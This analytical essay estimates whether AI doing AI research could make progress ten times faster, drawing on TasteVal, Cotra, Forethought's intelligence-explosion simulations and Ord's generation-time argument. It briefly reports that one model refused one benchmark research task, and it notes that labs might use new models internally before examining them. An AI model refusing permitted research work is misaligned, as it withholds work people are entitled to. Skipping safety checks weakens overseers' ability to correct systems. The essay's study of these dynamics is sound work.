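*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute was used to develop 36 training innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed on no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. However, among innovations that used significant resources, the compute requirement doubled every year. The half that needed little compute also may not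 have provided half the benefit, since Gundlach and colleagues found that a few changes account for most of the gain.

Past progress may also make scale look more necessary than it is, because researchers look for ideas that suit the computers they expect to have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods for large training runs because companies kept building larger clusters. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as many academics already do, though nobody knows how much they would find.

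To show how severe the limit could be, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models. In the usual one, capability is proportional to effective compute, so a tenfold better algorithm always gives ten times the result. In the extreme alternative,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If A and T both start at 1, improving the algorithm tenfold achieves nothing by itself. Once training compute has also grown tenfold, capability is 100 times its starting level. Better algorithms would pile up unused until the chips arrived. The real world is probably somewhere between the two.

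Frontier labs may be able to make more algorithmic progress on a fixed compute budget than the historical average suggests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that if algorithmic progress depends on scale, the gain available at a fixed budget could be much larger when that budget is large. A company that stopped adding chips in 2026 would still have far more than researchers had in 2017, and small experiments by themselves would be a poor guide to what it could achieve.

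### A direct test of judgement against compute

All this evidence about substitution is indirect, because it comes from budgets, other industries or the history of algorithms. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much compute better research choices can save. They define research taste as picking good problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it tests only the other two skills.

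Its eight tasks cover areas such as choosing training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers, but they published one they didn't use. In that task, the researcher selects 500 million tokens from a messy pool of 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts text in each language.

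The model under test only describes experiments, to separate judgement from programming skill. A second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall. The 24 human experts had the same limits and the same AI coder. At least two worked on each task, after paid time to read the relevant research. They couldn't use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task set the standard.

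The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs ÷ chip time the model needs, for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It would typically need about 17 hours of chip time where the best expert needed 40. It also cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

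This is good evidence that better thinking can replace some experiment compute. Better thinking acts like an increase in K in the production function. If the gain carried over to a real lab and was just as large relative to the lab's own researchers, a K of 2.3 would raise the ceiling from 2 to 4.6 at p = −1, and from 32 to 74 at p = −0.2. A model that only counts workers leaves this effect out.

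Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to testing the quantity of labour, rather than the quality of research choices, by making Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. The model had to produce at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle, unless the experiment finished first. It then started to read more widely, predict results and decide in advance when it would abandon a run. Total cost rose 53% and compute efficiency rose 1.38-fold, but the confidence interval for the efficiency figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

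Prediction could save more compute in future by letting researchers skip experiments whose results they can already predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier results in the same run. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. If the current trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

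A higher multiplier doesn't necessarily mean a much better final result. Models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of chip time used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Scores usually improve slowly late in a run, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score in half the time and then gain little from the remaining hours.

### What eight tasks cannot show

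The figure of 2.3 is uncertain. A model's multiplier often differs between tasks by orders of magnitude, so a different set of eight tasks could give a noticeably different average. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the tasks, so its score covers only the other seven. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's result.

TasteVal's experiments are tiny compared with frontier research. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 40 hours provide at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took more than three million times as much compute. TasteVal therefore can't test whether a model would recognise an idea that works only at large scale, or avoid one that looks good only in small tests, as Kaplan scaling did.

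TasteVal also measures compute that researchers use in sequence. A multiplier of two means reaching the same score in half the time on one chip, which doesn't mean that a lab with half as many chips could keep up. Researchers who run ten experiments in a row have nine chances to learn from the previous result, which they lose if they run all ten at once. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel research is probably growing faster, but they haven't measured it.

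The tasks also give unusually good feedback. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes and gives a clear number, whereas researchers at a frontier lab often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts it was compared with had still seen their scores. Still, the result suggests that some of the model's advantage depends on clear feedback.

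Models were also worse than the strongest experts at deciding whether a result was real. Those experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This matters more when one run costs millions of dollars, because a lab that follows up a chance result at full size can't cheaply discover the mistake.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either, and 40 hours on one chip is very little time to do so. TasteVal therefore can't show whether AI could make a discovery like the transformer, the kind that accounts for most of the gains Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.

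The test does not cover choosing which problem to work on, and AI looks weaker at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models predicted broad directions well but fell far behind on specific methods. However, both tests reward agreement with people, so a good idea that no human researcher had would score poorly.

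## What tenfold faster AI progress would require

A lab whose researchers work ten times faster gets less than ten times as much AI progress, because the researchers still need compute to test their ideas and better software is only one source of progress. Developers also train larger models on more chips. "Ten times faster" can therefore describe three different situations. The table compares them on the assumptions that software has supplied half to two thirds of AI progress, that labour and compute matter equally in research, that p in the production function is between 0 and −0.2, and that compute keeps growing at its old rate.

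| Claim | Labour uplift | Speed of software progress | Pace of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold labour uplift | 10 | 2.8–3.2 | 1.9–2.4 |
| Tenfold software progress | 100–810 | 10 | 5.5–7 |
| Tenfold pace multiplier | 210–62,000 | 14.5–19 | 10 |

The first claim may already be true at Anthropic, where staff informally report an uplift of about 12. The third is far from true, since METR estimates the company's pace multiplier at about 2. The first row shows that these two figures are consistent.

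### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimate to the labour uplift that could produce it. The calculation has four steps, and each depends on a disputed assumption.

The first step separates software from training compute. Suppose software efficiency and training compute each used to double once a year, so that effective compute doubled twice a year. If effective compute now doubles four times a year and training compute still doubles once, software must be doubling three times. In general:

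pace multiplier = s × speed of software progress + (1 − s) × speed of compute growth

Here s is the share of past progress that came from software, and both speeds equal 1 at the old rate. To double the overall pace, software must progress 3 times as fast if s is a half and 2.5 times as fast if s is two thirds, which matches Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3. This calculation assumes that growth in training compute didn't speed up, and METR is confident that faster compute growth didn't cause the acceleration. It also assumes that gains from software and compute add up on a logarithmic scale, which is less certain because Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable ideas yield larger gains as compute grows.

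Estimates of software's share, s, vary. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better methods raise the growth in effective compute to more than 30-fold. At 30-fold, software's share is 56%. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. With the same growth in compute, these would make the share 42%, 45% and 60%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 4- to 5-fold, but its confidence intervals range from no progress to 10-fold. A share of half to two thirds is therefore reasonable but perhaps a little high.

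In the second step, Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not have caused all the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone accounts for a pace multiplier of 1.7. That would require software progress to be 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, which is near the bottom of Cotra's range.

The third step estimates how much labour the faster software progress would take. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, that p is 0, and that experiment compute is no higher than its old trend. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

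The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Labs used to make up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips, but hiring hasn't sped up along with progress, so AI must provide more and more uplift just to keep progress at twice its old pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift might need to be about 10, though it could easily be much higher or lower.

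Other estimates of the labour uplift needed to double the pace vary more widely. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gets 5.3 by weighting labour slightly more than compute and putting software's share at two thirds. He says the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8. Anthropic said in April that doubling its pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. That would be about 40 if the observed uplift was its reported fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic hasn't published its method, and Greenblatt thought an uplift of 40 would much more than double the pace.

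The third step is the easiest to dispute. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to give its faster researchers proportionally more compute. If it did so, labour and compute would have risen together, and an uplift of only 2.5 to 3 could have doubled the pace, whatever the value of p. Otherwise, the same software speed would require an uplift of 6 to 9.

A small experiment also suggests caution about an uplift of 10. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. If Fable 5 provides a tenfold uplift over working without AI, Opus 4.6 must already have provided one of 5.6, well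 above Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 in April. But the pilot covered only one task, and Anthropic's staff were describing internal models that may be stronger than Fable 5.

### The same steps for a tenfold pace

Cotra's method can also show what a tenfold pace would require. The figures that follow are an extension of the method and not Cotra's own estimates. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then

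speed of software progress = 1 + 9 ÷ s

Software would have to advance 14.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds of progress and 19 times as fast if it supplies half. The growth of training compute makes little difference to these figures. The range would be 14 to 18 if training compute grew 16-fold a year instead of fourfold, and 15 to 20 if it stopped growing.

The labour uplift depends much more on the assumptions. With labour and compute equally important, it is:

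| p | Highest possible speed of software progress | Labour uplift for a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No ceiling | 210–360 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 6,700–62,000 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | No amount is enough |
| −1 | 2 | No amount is enough |

At p = −0.2, the target is close enough to the ceiling that each further gain takes an enormous amount of labour. If p is below about −0.26, a tenfold pace is impossible without more experiment compute than the old trend provides. Davidson's preferred range for p, between −0.2 and 0, is only just above this threshold, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are on opposite sides of it.

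Even the most favourable row would require a very unusual company. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes a hypothetical company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Multiplying the two gives 900 times the labour, but the true uplift would be lower because 30 copies working in parallel achieve less than one person with 30 times as long. This company might therefore only just reach the row's range of 210 to 360.

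The required uplift depends almost as much on the relative importance of labour and compute as on p. Greenblatt's preferred formula multiplies labour to the power 0.55 by compute to the power 0.45. If software supplies two thirds of progress, the formula gives a required uplift of about 130. Greenblatt considers powers of labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the required uplift falls from 7,400 at 0.3 to 46 at 0.7. Greenblatt also trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold, and all of these results lie outside that range.

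A tenfold pace would be even harder to reach if software played a smaller role. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes the progress of the most advanced models mainly to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers. Methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. If these were the only two contributors, software's share of progress would be 19%. Software would then have to progress 48 times as fast to reach a tenfold pace, which at p = 0 would require a labour uplift of about 2,300.

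A share of 19% is probably too low. The 7.5-fold gain leaves out developers' own methods, and the same study found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach a given ability. METR's estimate is also hard to reconcile with a 19% share. At that share, a pace doubled by AI would imply an uplift of nearly 40, more than three times what Anthropic's staff report.

Forethought's median estimate is that, just after AI took over all research on AI software, software would progress 8 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a range from 2 to 32 times. If software supplies half to two thirds of AI progress, the median implies that overall progress would be 4.5 to 5.7 times as fast. Full automation of software research would therefore probably not bring a tenfold pace immediately, although it would in the upper part of Forethought's range.

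### If researchers had more compute

Compute for experiments will grow a lot before 2030. Kwa calculates in a note for METR that tripling compute each year raises total research input by a factor of about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold in two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times faster.

That figure is best read as a measure of research effort, not of progress. Compute also grew rapidly in earlier years, but software progress didn't become 1.6 times faster every year, because the extra effort mostly went into offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The old pace already reflects ordinary growth in compute, so only experiment compute above the old trend makes a tenfold pace easier to reach.

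The next table shows how much labour uplift a tenfold pace would require if there were more experiment compute than the trend provides. Doubling the efficiency of experiments counts the same as doubling the chips.

| Experiment compute compared with trend | p = 0 | p = −0.2 | p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 210–360 | 6,700–62,000 | Impossible |
| 2.3 times | 91–160 | 280–790 | Impossible |
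| 4 times | 53–90 | 83–185 | Impossible |
| 10 times | 21–36 | 22–40 | 26–190 |

When p is negative, a moderate amount of extra compute makes a large difference because it raises the ceiling. With ten times the compute, the disagreement over p hardly matters unless p is close to −1. But few developers could obtain that much by buying chips. A company whose compute normally quadruples every year would need 640 times as much after three years, while the world's total is likely to grow about tenfold.

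Using chips more efficiently is a better prospect. The second row uses Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier on TasteVal. If that multiplier applied to a frontier lab's experiments, it would cut the required uplift at p = −0.2 by a factor of at least 24. At the recent rate, the multiplier would double twice more in six months, reaching 9.2. However, nobody has shown that AI saves as much compute on experiments that use thousands of chips.

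A developer could also give researchers a larger share of its chips. The third row gives an upper limit, since even a company that gave up all its customers and final training runs would increase its experiment compute less than fourfold. Epoch AI notes that some of the compute used before a final run goes to making synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases, so not all of it tests new ideas. Outsiders may be able to see a partial shift towards research, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute.

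Compute could also fall below its old trend. If the world's compute grows tenfold by the end of 2029 instead of 16-fold, and experiment compute falls short by the same proportion, the required uplift rises to between 340 and 580 at p = 0 and to at least 480,000 at p = −0.2. Numbers that large mainly show that a tenfold pace would be close to the maximum possible, and that a modest shortage of chips could put it out of reach.

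### Whether better ideas escape the calculation

The calculation treats AI as a way to get more work done, but AI could also have better ideas than people do. Some of that benefit fits into the formula. A researcher with better judgement is worth several ordinary ones, which raises labour uplift. Such a researcher also designs more informative experiments, which has the same effect as more compute.

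Davidson goes further in a note for Forethought and questions the formula itself. Researchers may have several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments, giving models better tools, or having models generate useful training data. They need only one that uses little compute, and would choose whichever made the best use of plentiful labour. Davidson's extreme example is that unlimited AI researchers could replace an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. That would be absurdly wasteful, but it shows that the ceiling can't be a strict law.

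Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for the largest models of 2017 77-fold. If software normally becomes 3.5 times as efficient each year, that saving equals about three and a half years of progress. For software to advance 14.5 to 19 times as fast as normal, researchers would need a discovery as valuable as the transformer every two or three months.

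AI might manage this, but the lack of truly new components in the TasteVal submissions is not encouraging. Some kinds of software improvement also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity. Better ideas can improve it by at most a factor of two.

More copies of today's AI may not make up for a lack of good ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that standard models treat a large enough group of first-year computer science students as equal to Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. As AI labour becomes plentiful, the human tasks hold everything up:

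highest possible labour uplift = 1 ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^2.56

The exponent comes from Tadepalli's assumption about how easily one research task can replace another. Even with unlimited chips, a tenfold uplift requires AI that can do at least 59% of research tasks, an uplift of 210 to 360 requires 88% to 90%, and one of 6,700 to 62,000 requires 97% to 99%. So if p were −0.2, an AI that lacked the judgement for the hardest tenth of research could not speed up progress tenfold.

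### Reaching a tenfold pace and keeping it

All these figures apply to the moment when progress becomes ten times faster than before. One month at that pace would produce ten months of ordinary progress, which might be enough for one new model. A full year would produce a decade's worth, and researchers would use up the easy ideas much faster than they do now.

In the standard model of research, software can keep advancing 14.5 times as fast only if research effort also grows 14.5 times as fast. If the combined effort from people, AI and chips used to double every year, which is probably an underestimate for the leading labs, a lab would have to double it every 19 to 25 days to hold a tenfold pace. Neither hiring nor chip production can grow nearly that fast, so nearly all the growth would have to come from AI that kept getting better at research.

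## Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

AI that keeps getting better at research could keep increasing the research effort that goes into improving AI. Davidson divides this loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Ideas also get harder to find as software improves, which slows the loop. In a software intelligence explosion, AI increases research effort faster than ideas get harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating on the chips a lab already has.

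### When progress accelerates on fixed compute

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper that Davidson and Houlden wrote for Forethought, adapts an equation that economists use for technological progress in general. With the number of chips fixed, it becomes:

growth rate of software = k × L^m ÷ E^d

E is software efficiency, L is research labour and k is a constant that includes the fixed compute. The labour exponent, m, sets how much progress speeds up when labour grows. If m is 0.3, doubling labour makes progress 23% faster. The diminishing-returns exponent, d, sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If d is 0.25, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 16% slower if labour stays the same.

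Once AI does all the research, labour grows in step with efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The equation then simplifies to:

growth rate of software = k × E^(m − d)

The returns to software research, r, equal m ÷ d. As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Forethought assumes that software doubled every three months before full automation and that automation initially makes progress 8 times as fast, so the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(d − m) times as long as the one before. In the table, each doubling is one generation of AI, and m is 0.3, Forethought's median.

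| r | First generation | Second | Third | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 11.4 days | 10.1 days | 8.9 days | 3.8 days | 70 days |
| 1.2 | 11.4 days | 11.0 days | 10.6 days | 8.3 days | 98 days |
| 0.6 | 11.4 days | 13.1 days | 15.0 days | 40 days | 230 days |

After three generations, it would be hard to tell from noisy data whether r was 1.2 or slightly below 1. By the tenth, progress in the top row is ten times as fast as in the bottom row. But even in the bottom row, software improves about a thousandfold in 230 days, which would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. A lab could therefore make extraordinary progress in a year with r below 1 if full automation gave it a large enough initial boost.

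The equation also assumes that p, the substitution parameter for labour and compute, is 0. If p is negative, a loop could start above the threshold and later fall below it.

### Evidence on the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r from past progress. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort keeps growing, the extra effort must be just offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort. In an earlier paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson compared the two growth rates in several areas of machine learning and computer science. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1.

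The best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden start from that figure and make five adjustments to apply it to fully automated AI research on fixed hardware.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | Computer vision data |
| Better models as well as cheaper ones | 2.8 | A more capable researcher is worth more than an extra copy |
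| Improvements after initial training | 4 | Better prompting, tools and fine-tuning also help |
| No growth in experiment compute | 3 | Past researchers had more chips every year |
| No larger clusters | 1.7 | Some past ideas worked only at a new scale |
| Easy ideas used up before full automation | 1.2 | Returns fall as software nears its limits |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a 60% chance that r is above 1 when automation begins. Most of the adjustments are educated guesses, and the median is so close to 1 that a small change to any of them could push it below 1. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden use 2. If they had used 1.7, the final estimate would have been almost exactly 1.

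The adjustment for larger clusters may be too small. It comes from two estimates of how quickly image-recognition software improved. Efficiency doubled every 9 months on one measure, but only every 16 months when researchers held performance fixed. Gundlach and colleagues have since found that most of the gain they could reconstruct in language models came from two changes whose value grows with scale. If future ideas are similar, a lab with a fixed cluster would find fewer useful ones than the 16-month figure implies.

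Davidson made a "moderate update" towards an explosion after newer evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Davidson's view changed most on the first link, from capability to research labour, because a modest rise in capability seems to have produced much more labour. It changed much less on the second link, from labour to total effort.

Davidson also argues that if progress doubled without much help from AI, ordinary research effort must have produced more than expected, which strengthens the third link. The argument holds only if the gains continue. A new training method such as reinforcement learning can make progress easy for a year or two before its gains run out, and an estimate of r from those years would be too high.

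### What the Forethought simulations found

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations of what happens after AI can do all AI research, drawing the inputs at random from ranges they considered reasonable.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Labour exponent (m) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
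| Distance to the limits of software, in years of past AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In about 60% of the simulations, software alone compressed more than three years of AI progress into one. In about 20%, it compressed more than ten years into one. The chance of ten years' progress within four months was about 10%. The paper counts past gains from both software and compute in a "year of progress" and credits half to each, so ten years of progress from software alone requires twenty years of software progress.

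Most of the acceleration in a typical simulation comes from the initial speed-up. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. A rough calculation with the median inputs shows that the feedback makes progress only about 30% faster before r drops below 1 and progress begins to slow.

The evidence for that jump is thin. Five AI researchers considered Forethought's hypothetical company with 30 fast AI copies of every employee. When asked directly, they gave an average answer that implied software would progress 10 times as fast. When they estimated the separate benefits, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their combined estimates implied 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 times to be cautious, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

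Some of these inputs are now out of date. An initial speed-up of 2 from full automation looks too low, since partial automation at Anthropic has apparently achieved that much. Removing the lowest values would raise the estimated chance of very fast progress.

The assumption of a sudden start is also out of date. A variant in which AI's contribution grows over five years fits 2026 better. If that growth began in October 2025, software in the median simulation would be progressing about two and a half times as fast a year later, close to what METR's estimate implies. The variant gives a 32% chance of ten years' progress in one year. However, it also starts with a higher r, because it models the loss of easy ideas directly, and it assumes more room for improvement.

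The paper assumes that effective compute grew tenfold a year, but recent estimates of 4.5-fold growth in training compute and 3.5-fold growth in software efficiency multiply to about 16-fold. At that rate, today's software is only 5 to 13 years of past progress from the same physical limits, instead of 6 to 16, so fewer simulations would show ten years of progress in one year.

The simulations leave out new chips, which would add as much as half a year of progress per year if training compute kept growing at its old rate. They also leave out any slowdown from pausing so that people can check that a new system is safe or understand what it has done.

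### Why progress can't become infinite

With r fixed at 2.4, the generations in the first table get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into about 100 days. Nobody expects that to happen, and Forethought avoids this result by limiting how far software can improve. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that time is also an obstacle.

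AI improves in steps, whereas standard growth equations treat improvement as continuous. Somebody has to design, train and start using a new system before it can help build the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If every generation takes at least three months, there can be at most four in a year. Each one improves AI by a finite amount, so the year's total improvement is finite, however large the individual improvements are.

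For growth to become infinite by a certain date, infinitely many generations must fit before it, so their durations must shrink towards zero quickly enough to have a finite sum. Ord describes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on chips whose speed keeps doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers think twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and so on, for a total of four years. If the durations instead shrank as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit and growth would never become infinite.

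Generation time differs from the doubling time in Forethought's equation. A loop that takes one month and doubles efficiency has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it, but only the shorter loop lets the better AI contribute after a month.

A minimum generation time still permits very fast growth. Suppose each generation takes three months, and four successive generations improve AI's efficiency tenfold, 100-fold, 10,000-fold and 100-million-fold. Efficiency would then rise 10¹⁵-fold in a year. Steady progress at ten times the past rate is much less extreme. Each three-month generation would have to deliver two and a half years of past progress, which is nearly the gap between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's o3. If generations took one month, each would need to deliver only ten months of past progress.

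Ord thinks it plausible that progress will accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time reaches its minimum, and eventually level off near some limit.

A few years of measuring r also can't settle whether growth would run to infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, progress would be accelerating, but it would never reach infinity even if that pattern continued. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier labs to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

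### What sets the generation time

The training run is probably the longest stage in making a new flagship model. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 models and found that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a frontier run would last about seven and a half months in December 2026. Epoch AI expected training times to reach an economic limit of about nine months in 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

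The limit exists because a long run has to start with older methods and chips. A developer that starts later has less time before a given deadline, but makes better use of it. If the gains from waiting compound at a steady rate, the best duration is:

longest worthwhile run in years = 1 ÷ ln(yearly software gain × yearly chip gain)

Epoch AI estimates a threefold yearly gain from software and a 1.35-fold gain from chips. With these values, the formula gives 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

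Faster software progress shortens the limit on the length of a run. If software advances 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, as METR's estimate implies for Anthropic, the formula gives a limit of between three and four months. A tenfold overall pace requires software to advance 14.5 to 19 times as fast, which shortens the limit to about two and a half to three weeks. A developer that could add new methods partway through a run would have less reason to keep it short.

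On the same chips, a one-month training run uses less than an eighth of the compute of an 8.6-month run, so software has to become more than eight times as efficient to produce an equally good model. Forethought tested how much this matters by assuming that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Software then needs about six doublings, instead of five, to double its pace of progress. The estimated chances of making three or ten years' progress in one year barely changed.

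Developers can improve an AI system without training a new model, either by fine-tuning an existing one or by improving its scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions. Ord notes that an AI could redesign its own scaffold within seconds, but expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. The fastest feedback loops therefore probably can't take progress very far.

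Experiments can also take a long time, and more chips don't shorten a sequence in which each test depends on the last result. More efficient software can shorten each experiment, but testing whether a method works at huge scale may still require a fairly large training run.

Testing and deployment are harder to speed up if people remain involved. Suppose a generation of models takes three months of research, seven of training and two of testing and deployment. If AI makes the research ten times faster and the developer cuts training to one month, the total falls from twelve months to 3.3, and testing and deployment take up two of those months. A lab could shorten this stage by using new models internally before examining them thoroughly. METR needed eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and at ten times the ordinary pace, the company would make more than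 two years' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

### The slower loops through hardware

AI can also improve the computers it runs on. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the software loop from two others. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips. The paper measures the room for improvement in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

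| Loop | Time for one round | Rounds before 2030 | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Weeks to months | Several to dozens | About 13 orders of magnitude |
| New chip designs on existing production lines | About a year at best | Two or three | About 2 with current technology, shared with new processes |
| New manufacturing processes | Five to seven years | None | About 6 for chip technology in total |
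| More factories | Three to five years | One at most | About 5 using energy captured on Earth |

How long the hardware loops take depends on the lead times for chips and factories. Even if AI could design a chip instantly, manufacturing and assembly would take most of a year. A factory that AI helped plan now would open too late for its chips to help build another factory before 2030.

Only the software loop can therefore compound many times before 2030, though the hardware loops can still help it. If AI produced a chip in 2028 that did twice as much work per watt, researchers could run more experiments in the same buildings, but that would be a single gain on top of planned improvements. Hardware feedback matters much more after 2030, when it could keep progress going after software reaches its limits.

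### How much better software could get

The estimates of software's limits start from the human brain, which performs roughly 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research will need 10²⁸ operations to train. If the two are equally capable, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient, with a plausible range of 100 to 1 million times.

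The brain is probably far from optimal too. The Chinchilla rule calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of information in 30 years, counting one per second. If the same rule applied to brains, a model could match a brain with about 30,000 times less training compute. People also spend most of their time learning things unrelated to their jobs, often from poor explanations. Brain cells also communicate slowly and must fit inside a skull.

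Davidson and Houlden multiply these and other possible gains, then reduce the highest total because some gains may overlap. They conclude that learning efficiency could improve by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond a human's, for a total gain of 6 to 16. Davidson and colleagues reach their estimate of 13 with the same approach but assume a larger training run.

These figures are plausible physical limits but weak forecasts. The brain may not learn by anything like the Chinchilla rule, and researchers may never find the possible gains. The largest observed improvement Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold fall over three years in the compute needed to train a model like GPT-2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they mention as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would continue for more than one order of magnitude.

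How much further software can improve matters more for sustaining ten times the past pace of progress than for reaching it. Forethought assumes that effective compute grew tenfold a year in the past, so one order of magnitude equals a year of past progress. If Erdil and Barnett are right, software could sustain ten times that pace for only about five weeks. Sustaining it for a full year would take ten orders of magnitude, near the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range.

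### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that METR's findings, taken at face value, imply "extreme superintelligence within a year". Häggström's *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026) quotes the reasoning at length. About a year's worth of AI progress took Anthropic from a modest acceleration to a doubled pace. At the new pace, another year's worth of progress would take six months, after which the pace should have doubled again. The next two doublings would take three months and six weeks.

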